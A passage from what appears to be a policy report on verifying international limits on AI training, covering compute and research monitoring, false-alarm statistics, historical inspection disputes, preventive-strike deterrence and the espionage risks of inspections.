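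The AI Futures Project would rely instead on making AI research public, while keeping customers' conversations private. Each country would regulate its own companies and let others verify the results. This would be less intrusive for staff, but companies would lose their trade secrets, and someone would still have to check that they had published everything.

MIRI's draft goes further because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make limits on chips alone ineffective. At the historical rate of improvement, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters each year. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they propose to stop research that improves the algorithms.

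The restricted subjects include better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Governments would have to prevent banned research in their territory, and could not fund it, publish it or allow anyone to teach it.

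To verify compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track where they were employed. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If several leading researchers changed jobs without explanation, that might be a sign of a secret program that satellites could not detect.

The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials set the criteria. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Regularly interviewing 5,000 people might be feasible, but the draft also covers new approaches to AI that might take only a few researchers and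 ordinary computers, and its authors admit that these would be difficult to detect. A researcher's own government may also supervise the interviews, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of their government's officials.

### Cost and readiness

The equipment is probably affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for the AI Futures Project's plan would cost less than $10 billion, and expects monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Cankaya says a retrofit should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, though this is a target rather than an estimate from a working system. For 100,000 H100s at the price assumed in MIRI's draft, 1% would be about $31 million and 10% about $310 million.

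These figures leave out the inspectors' salaries, delays to legitimate work and the value of any secrets that leak. Under MIRI's draft, the largest loss would probably be the benefits of the AI that people were forbidden to build.

Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could start at once if the host allowed them. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, although others would need large investments in new equipment.

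Scher and colleagues expect monitoring features inside the chips to take two to five years to develop to a standard that could resist a capable state acting in secret. Manufacturing new chips or modifying old ones would then take more time. Until that is done, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at the site or have the chips switched off.

Cankaya hopes to avoid the wait by using parts already on sale, in a system that engineers could install within weeks or months. But the design is still a draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes, and some related techniques are far from ready. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, proving that a rack's memory had been erased took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government prepare verification measures with China,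 and called for test sites and a first fully verifiable data center. For the next few years, strict verification would therefore require many inspectors to work inside other parties' facilities.

### The surveillance objection

When the AI Futures Project published its plan, several critics said that enforcing it would require a "global panopticon." In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander argues in reply that the rules on chips resemble American rules on prescription drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients, but they have not made the country a dictatorship. He thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate because there are fewer of them than drug factories and they belong to larger companies.

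He expects the plan to raise chip prices by a few percent and to make the chip industry, which now faces about an average amount of regulation, one of the most heavily regulated in the United States. Ordinary phones and laptops would need no license. Training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, by the plan's estimate, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. He also points out that governments already do much of what the critics fear. Banks report suspicious payments, and in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers, and their customers' customers, for some sales to China.

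Alexander concedes that the plan has drawbacks. After 2030, it would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer computers grew enough, governments might have to tax them or require chips that could not train AI. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

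Alexander's reply is convincing about registering factories and large data centers, but the comparison with Xanax works only if governments can tolerate some undetected violations. Drug regulators don't promise to find every diverted pill. Alexander separates the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it, and notes that the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and searches of people in the street. A government that had to find every hidden cluster of 17 chips would face pressure to use similar powers. The plan he defends can avoid this because it is designed to work even if there is a small covert project.

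The reply also doesn't cover controls on research. Alexander defends rules about chips, data centers and the release of models, and the plan he describes requires companies to publish their methods. Under MIRI's draft, some scientists would be forbidden to publish or teach, their employment would be tracked, and officials from a rival country would question them. The closest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The law's constitutionality is still unresolved. The government dropped a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule.

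In response to this objection, Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the powers in their draft. But they argue that the present race is more dangerous to liberty, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is serious only for readers who expect superintelligence soon. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards, which would help most in countries where courts can overrule the government. A government without such limits would gain an internationally approved reason to keep lists of its scientists and question them about their work.

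## False alarms and what follows from them

As in the earlier plutonium example, inspectors searching for covert training runs miss fewer violations if they lower the alarm threshold, but they also flag more innocent sites, such as hospitals, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Only better evidence lets them catch more violations without raising more false alarms. Seismologists gained such evidence when they learned to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

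### Rare violations among many sites

Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 candidate sites, and five of them hide violations. The table compares two detectors.

| Violations detected | False-alarm rate | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4.95 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |

If a detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, about 95 of every 100 alarms are false. Innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 1,999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. Most of the less sensitive detector's alarms are real, but it fails a worst-case standard because it misses half the violations.

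The 99% detector also needs better evidence than the 50% detector. Suppose measurements at innocent and guilty sites follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, σ. The 50% detector needs the two averages to be 3.7σ apart. If inspectors keep that instrument and lower the alarm threshold until it catches 99% of violations, its false-alarm rate rises to about 8%. It then flags about 820 innocent sites, and only about one alarm in 170 is real. To catch 99% of violations with a 1% false-alarm rate, inspectors would need an instrument that puts the averages 4.65σ apart.

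The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common cheating is. If 100 of the 10,000 sites were cheating, half of the 99% detector's alarms would be real, whereas if no sites were cheating, every alarm would be false. Two governments can therefore reasonably disagree about the same alarm because one suspected more cheating to begin with.

The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need more than five years to visit all 105 flagged sites. If they chose 20 at random in the first year, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the five violations, but almost no chance of finding all five.

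### Screening in two stages

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by screening every site with an inexpensive test and then checking the flagged sites more closely. Suppose the closer check also catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, and that its errors are independent of the initial screen's. Of the 105 flagged sites, inspectors would on average confirm 4.9 violations and accuse one innocent owner. About 83% of accusations would be correct, and the two checks together would catch 98% of violations.

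In exchange, 100 innocent owners have to accept the closer check. The closer check also can't recover a violation that the initial screen missed, so inspectors have to make that screen sensitive and accept the extra visits. The errors of the two checks also have to be unrelated. A hospital that looks suspicious because of its large cooling plant will probably look suspicious again in satellite heat measurements, but a visitor who finds no AI chips inside is using different evidence.

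Under Huber's October 2026 proposal for checking compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, an inspecting spacecraft would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each of the 7,852 Starlink satellites and look for neutrons from nuclear fission. Huber sets the detection probability at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, so one pass through the constellation would wrongly flag about eight satellites. If exactly one satellite carried a warhead, only about one alarm in ten would be real.

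An inspecting spacecraft would then return to each flagged satellite and measure gamma rays. After each pulse of the beam, chains of fission in a warhead keep producing gamma rays for about a thousandth of a second, whereas gamma rays from a lump of depleted uranium, which might serve as harmless ballast, practically stop after ten millionths of a second. Because the return visit supplies this new kind of evidence, it can clear a wrongly flagged satellite.

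A second inspection also requires more access. The inspector would have to come within 0.55 km, compared with up to 1.76 km for the initial check, or use a higher radiation dose from 0.7 km. Huber would allow flagged satellites up to ten times the dose permitted for the others. The treaty would need rules for when a second inspection takes place, how close the inspector may come and when it must break off. These burdens would fall on only about one satellite in a thousand. However, the error rates come from simulations, and engineers have not yet built a suitable laser for use in space.

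For AI, inspectors can check an undeclared building more closely by visiting it, but checking more closely what declared chips have been computing may involve code and data that the developer has good reasons to protect.

### Judging an alarm

A second look will often leave the evidence unclear, and Baker and colleagues list several possible responses, from mild to severe. The inspecting side can begin by asking for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts that both sides already know. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can investigate the suspected organization more closely, for instance by interviewing more of its staff or checking a larger sample of its computations. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant remeasure its whole inventory. This is slow and expensive, and the expense gives the host a reason to keep good records.

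More intrusive steps might follow. Tests that normally return only "compliant" or "not compliant" could reveal more detail, and inspectors might eventually read the code themselves. In an emergency, they could demand that the host switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips but not at a hidden site, and the economic cost would be high. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to keep a state from splitting one serious violation into a series of ambiguous ones.

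Clarification and political deliberation take time. Baker and colleagues point out that if they take days, detecting a violation a few hours sooner may not help much. A joint secretariat can gather the evidence and recommend a conclusion, but each government will decide for itself whether to believe it.

An accused state may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign of a violation, as the nuclear nonproliferation system does, or making refusal itself a breach. Without such a rule, a cheater could block every inspection that might expose it. But innocent states also refuse, because of military secrets, pride or fear of setting a precedent, and presuming guilt would turn those refusals into more false alarms.

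### Two searches that found nothing

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that officials thought they had "solid gold intelligence". The CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if it learned of the accusation, so the United States waited until the ship had left Chinese ports. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, but the crew had packed the cargo so tightly that nobody could open the container.

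China denied the charge. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin told visiting US congressmen that the ship was not carrying the chemicals, and that China offered to allow a check in Dubai. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), American warships followed the *Yinhe* for weeks, and several ports became reluctant to let it dock. Saudi Arabia finally offered to act as a neutral third party. At the port of Dammam, American, Chinese and Saudi officials opened the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then searched all the other containers and found no chemicals.

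The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded a formal apology and $13 million. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate" but did not formally apologize. Tkacik thought the lasting damage was to American credibility, because China kept citing the *Yinhe* when dismissing later intelligence about its arms exports. Some of those later accusations may well have been true, so a false alarm can make later, accurate warnings less useful.

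Even a complete search didn't prove China's innocence to everyone. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post criticized some American officials for now speculating that the crew had unloaded the chemicals at an earlier port or thrown them into the sea, although the US Navy had been watching the ship. Tkacik never found out whether the intelligence was simply wrong or China had planted it to embarrass the United States. An accused AI power would face the same difficulty. It could show that a building contained no chips on the day of a visit, but without continuous records it could not show that nobody had moved chips out the week before.

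The suspected site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was harder to visit. North Korea had frozen its plutonium program under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, but in 1998 American officials suspected that it was secretly building a nuclear facility underground. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling water.

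In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, pointed out that the country put all kinds of facilities underground. He believed that intelligence officials were leaking the story to influence American policy, and urged the government to insist on a visit before drawing conclusions.

At talks in November 1998, North Korea refused access on terms the United States would accept, as the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported. It also asked for $300 million. Under a rule that treated refusal as proof of guilt, North Korea would have been in breach at that point. The United States kept negotiating and reached an agreement in March 1999.

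Fourteen Americans visited in May. According to the official report, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces, they spent two full days underground after an initial tour, measured and filmed all the tunnels, and moved around at their own pace. The tunnels were unfinished and mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present". Its experts returned a year later and found the site unchanged, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

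The Arms Control Association says that North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and that the United States agreed in return for the visit to a pilot project to help it grow potatoes. North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, which NTI values at about $300 million. The United States insisted that its food aid was humanitarian, but the amount suggests that it was also payment for the visit. If a state can get this much aid for showing an empty tunnel, it has a reason to dig more.

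The Americans were wrong about the tunnels, but their broader suspicion of North Korea was justified. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) names Kumchang-ri as a probable site for testing the high explosives used in nuclear weapons. That site may or may not be the complex the Americans visited. In the late 1990s, North Korea was also acquiring equipment from Pakistan to enrich uranium elsewhere.

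### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Outsiders made opposite mistakes about Iraq. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent billions of dollars on a secret program to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its methods used giant electromagnets, a 1940s technique that Western analysts had thought obsolete. Iraq also hid an offensive biological weapons program from UN inspectors until 1995.

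Missing Iraq's nuclear program could have had terrible consequences. Iraq had already invaded Iran and Kuwait, and might have had a nuclear weapon within a few years. Its defeat in the war over Kuwait prevented this, and other governments learned the extent of the program only afterward.

American analysts remembered this failure when they assessed Iraq in 2002, and they were more inclined to suspect the worst. Their evidence had also become older and thinner because UN inspectors had left the country in 1998. That October, a US National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the views of all the intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

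Much of the evidence was ambiguous or bad. Some analysts thought the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Energy Department thought, correctly, that they were for ordinary rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented it and whom the CIA had not questioned.

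Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the suspected stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

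Iraq was in an unusually poor position to prove its innocence. It had destroyed many weapons secretly and without proper records, so it could not account for them when inspectors asked. It had also lied repeatedly in the 1990s, and the gaps in its accounts looked like concealment to governments that already distrusted it. In addition, Saddam Hussein didn't want Iran to be certain the weapons were gone.

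A 2005 presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The intelligence was not its only cause, and better intelligence might not have prevented it.

These cases show that the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response, since the accusers in the *Yinhe* and Kumchang-ri cases waited for a search. They don't show that false alarms are generally worse than missed violations, because a missed Iraqi bomb might have been as bad as the 2003 war or worse. After the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991, governments improved the evidence by giving the IAEA wider access to undeclared sites. American analysts also became more suspicious, which without better evidence mostly made false alarms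 more likely.

### When waiting looks fatal

Deliberation is valuable if there is time for it. Suppose a government receives one of the alarms in the example above, which has a 4.7% chance of being real. A strike on the site does 1 unit of harm whether or not there is a covert program there, and it always stops the program if there is one. A covert program that succeeds does L units of harm. Striking is then better than ignoring the alarm if L is more than about 21.

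The government could also investigate for a month and strike only if it confirmed the violation, but a real program might succeed during that month. The table shows how large L must be for an immediate strike to have a lower expected cost than investigating first.

| Chance that a real program succeeds during the month | Loss (L) above which an immediate strike is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 243 |
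| 1 in 2 | 41 |
| Certain | 21 |

Someone who assumes that every covert run is decisive makes L enormous and may also believe that little time remains. Either belief favors striking sooner. If L is unlimited, the government should strike at once on any alarm, even one with a one-in-a-million chance of being real, so it has no reason to study the evidence. Sabotage is even more tempting because it costs less. If a secret cyberattack costs a tenth as much as a strike, every figure in the right-hand column is divided by ten. A government that sabotaged all 105 flagged sites would damage about 100 innocent ones.

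The calculation understates the risks of attacking, because a real strike could fail or lead to nuclear war. If the harm from a strike is also unlimited, worst-case reasoning provides no basis for choosing, as was the case when every option could end in defeat.

Some strategists think threats of sabotage could nevertheless keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that looked like an attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, however, a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone.

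The responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, large attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side to understand these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also propose inspections, partly so that states can spare data centers that run ordinary AI services.

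*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a system could arise by default. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, as when the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear program. But the paper adds that the system would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

Critics doubt that states could observe each other's AI progress well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. If the officials instead wait for clearer evidence and China really is racing, China dominates the world. Arnold fears that each side would feel it had to attack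 first, because it would expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough. A state might also spread false information to hide its progress, which would make reassuring evidence less convincing.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer red line than MAIM. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but progress toward superintelligence can look like ordinary research.

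Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, agreed escalation ladders and inspections reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, and mild early measures give a state a chance to reassure its rival before either takes drastic action. They also think vague red lines can work. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

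This reply is fair but incomplete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence as one way to slow AI development, similarly finds that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an open race. But inspections help only if governments wait for the results, and whether they wait depends on how much time they think they have. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that fully automated AI research could move so fast, over days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to respond. They answer that, in most projections, such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. The *Yinhe* was searched more than a month after the first intelligence report, and Americans entered Kumchang-ri six months after North Korea refused acceptable access. Disputes that long would be tolerable if a covert program needed years rather than weeks.

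Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter as much as inspectors' findings. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines when a state might go to war to stop a rival from developing AI that can match or exceed human abilities. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It notes that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. Leaders still need to know about the danger if it is real, but exaggerating how decisive a single run would be carries its own risk.

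A government can also make itself less vulnerable to a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to discourage conflict over AI by increasing the resilience of the systems and industries that AI depends on. They draw on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors restraint, mutual assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience can't prevent every form of defeat, but it could reduce the loss from a missed program and give governments more time to respond. In the calculation above, with a one-in-twelve chance that the program succeeds within a month, reducing the loss from 300 to 100 would change the best response from an immediate strike to an investigation.

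## Inspection as a channel for espionage

A government can investigate an alarm only if the other side lets its inspectors in. A state that is complying with an agreement may still refuse, because inspectors looking for forbidden training runs can also collect military and commercial secrets. This risk can prevent an agreement even when both sides want restraint.

### Why a compliant state might refuse access

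In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states seldom agree to limit arms because opening their territory to inspection would help an enemy. Arms races are so expensive that both rivals could usually gain from limits. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree, since inspection could calm that fear.

In their model, one state may secretly develop a weapon while another monitors it and rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discounting of later gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

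[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. G is the value of the finished weapon compared with detection and punishment, λ is the chance that the work succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of the work. On the left side, S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. A cheating state loses this reward if the weapon succeeds and becomes visible, or if monitoring detects the unfinished work, which it does with probability τ.

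Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G, the value of the weapon, is 60. Monitoring must then detect unfinished work at least 44% of the time to deter a state from building the weapon. But more monitoring also teaches the monitoring state how to fight or outbuild the other side, and at some point it would do better to abandon the agreement and use what it has learned. If that point is 60% detection, any level between 44% and 60% is acceptable to both states. If the weapon is worth 100 instead, deterrence requires 89% detection, which exceeds the 60% limit, so no level of monitoring is acceptable to both.

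A government that expects a covert run to be decisive gives G a very high value, so it will ask for more access than a rival can safely grant. In the model, however, the two sides could always make a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, even over a weapon that would quickly shift the balance of power, because monitoring could then be perfect and the monitoring state would be no more exposed than it was without a deal. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because inspectors have no perfect way to find hidden chips. The basic model also leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman acknowledge make a deal harder to sustain.

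The secrets that inspections put at risk are often weaknesses. In the early 1930s, British ministers opposed inspections of their forces because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem by doing without inspections. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so each navy could rely on its own spies to detect violations.

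According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented, since the rivals had plenty of other reasons to arm.

### Where AI falls among other technologies

Some technologies make this problem much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors may see.

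| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Treaties, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Treaties that relied on each side's own intelligence |
| Nuclear material production | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Spacecraft, from about 1970 | Hard to tell apart | Wide | No agreement on anti-satellite weapons |

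Nuclear inspections were tolerable because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

The same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, so verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required close inspection. But by the 1980s, satellites also supported conventional forces and many businesses. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures required for inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

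Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They found five technologies in it, and states reached an agreement on only one, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look like a civilian one until inspectors examine its code, and AI is spreading through so much of the economy and armed forces that inspectors may learn much else from the code. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than what they possess, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done.

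This forecast deserves weight, but it is an extrapolation. AI was not among the 24 technologies, because the study left out those that only enable or improve a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe were also thinking mainly of military applications, whereas the agreement in this report's main example covers large training runs. Daley places these somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. AI computing does better than biotechnology on the first scale, because inspectors can easily count the chips in a known cluster, though they cannot easily tell what the chips are computing. It does about as badly on the second, because the same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

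### What inspectors could learn in a data center

To check a declared training run, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts, records of use and details of the training itself. From these they could work out:

- how much computing power the state has, and how quickly it could redirect that power in a crisis
- which parts, power supplies or network links would cause the most trouble if they failed
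- which sites work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies
- how a leading laboratory organizes its training, including methods it has never published
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if inspectors or their equipment can reach them.

Model weights are the easiest secret for an inspector to carry away. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card. Knowledge of a data center's bottlenecks would help a rival choose targets under a doctrine such as MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

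Even summaries can reveal a lot. Daley notes that a series of routine reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. They could also store it and study it again years later with better AI, so a host has to consider what its data might reveal in the future.

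Stolen methods could speed up the covert projects that inspections are meant to detect. The earlier estimates of how long a covert project would take assumed that its researchers knew the same methods as the open developers. If their methods instead need four times as much computing power, 500,000 hidden chips do the work of 125,000. In the middle case of those estimates, where quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, the project would then take 28 years, or 14 if an inspector brings home the better methods. In Gan's model, halving the response window also doubles the rate of findings needed for a given chance of detection. An agreement that made all research public, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would leave no secret methods to steal, but inspectors could still steal military secrets.

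The two governments already suspect each other of taking AI technology. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and to open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Whichever account is right, American laboratories would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to their training code.

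### Three refusals

States with very different political systems have refused inspections or openness on these grounds. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed this "Open Skies" plan as espionage.

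The exchange was equal in form, but it would have revealed more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Much about American bases and factories was already public, while secrecy protected the Soviet Union by hiding both its targets and its weakness. American officials feared a large Soviet bomber force, but U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the country a year later, found far fewer bombers than expected. The offer may not have been entirely sincere. Eisenhower later told an interviewer that he had been sure the Soviets would turn it down.

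In Iraq, the fear of espionage was justified. While UN inspectors worked there in the 1990s, the United States was secretly trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US agents had also used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

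The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most sensitive for Saddam. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The agency that concealed the weapons programs also provided his bodyguards. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts had pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime.

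Historians still disagree about Saddam's motives. Koblentz found no evidence for the common view that he was trying to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons, and a good deal against it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the 2003 war, if the inspections had not threatened the regime. Their argument is plausible but impossible to test, and the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

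The United States has refused inspections too. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would put biodefense programs and companies' trade secrets at risk without catching determined cheaters. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant of the kind that could produce germs for weapons. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Some arms controllers thought the projects came close to violating the convention, and would have said the same if another country had run them.

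The American objection had some merit. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who look closely enough to tell the difference will also see how a company makes its products. But Daley points out that ordinary political disputes, including one about export controls, were also hindering the talks. Fear of espionage contributed to the failure, but it is hard to say how much.

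### Chinese statements on AI verification

Chinese officials have spoken in favor of international rules for AI, but have said much less about who would check compliance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. The one closest to verification is from a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. Xi did not say whether foreigners would do any of the monitoring. None of the statements in the collection accepts foreign inspection. MIRI wants a treaty, so it would probably have included such a statement if it had found one.

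The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In October, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide (People's Daily, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

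Chinese experts have been more specific. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing takes a position that an American arms controller could agree with almost entirely. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that rivals should not wait for trust before they cooperate. It calls for independent tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records afterward. The checks should be continuous and "jointly designed", and should not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also says that AI verification must be adversarial, as arms control was, because states may try to evade it.

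But Dong distrusts American safety language and thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect American companies and make export controls look respectable. To Beijing, a safety test based on American companies' closed models looks designed to serve those companies. Dong grants that Washington has little reason to be reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can verify.

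Dong's proposal concerns civilian models and does not cover searches for secret data centers. Rules on military AI would be harder to verify. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a commentator named Jin argues that both countries stayed out of the declaration partly because military AI involves defense secrets that make any international rule very difficult to verify.

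### How much a refusal proves

A state accused of cheating may object that the request for access is a pretext for spying, and its accuser may respond that the state is only trying to hide a violation, and either could be right. Refusing access is weaker evidence of cheating if innocent states often refuse too.

Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a covert program, and expects a guilty rival to refuse an inspection 90% of the time. The table shows how its estimate should change.

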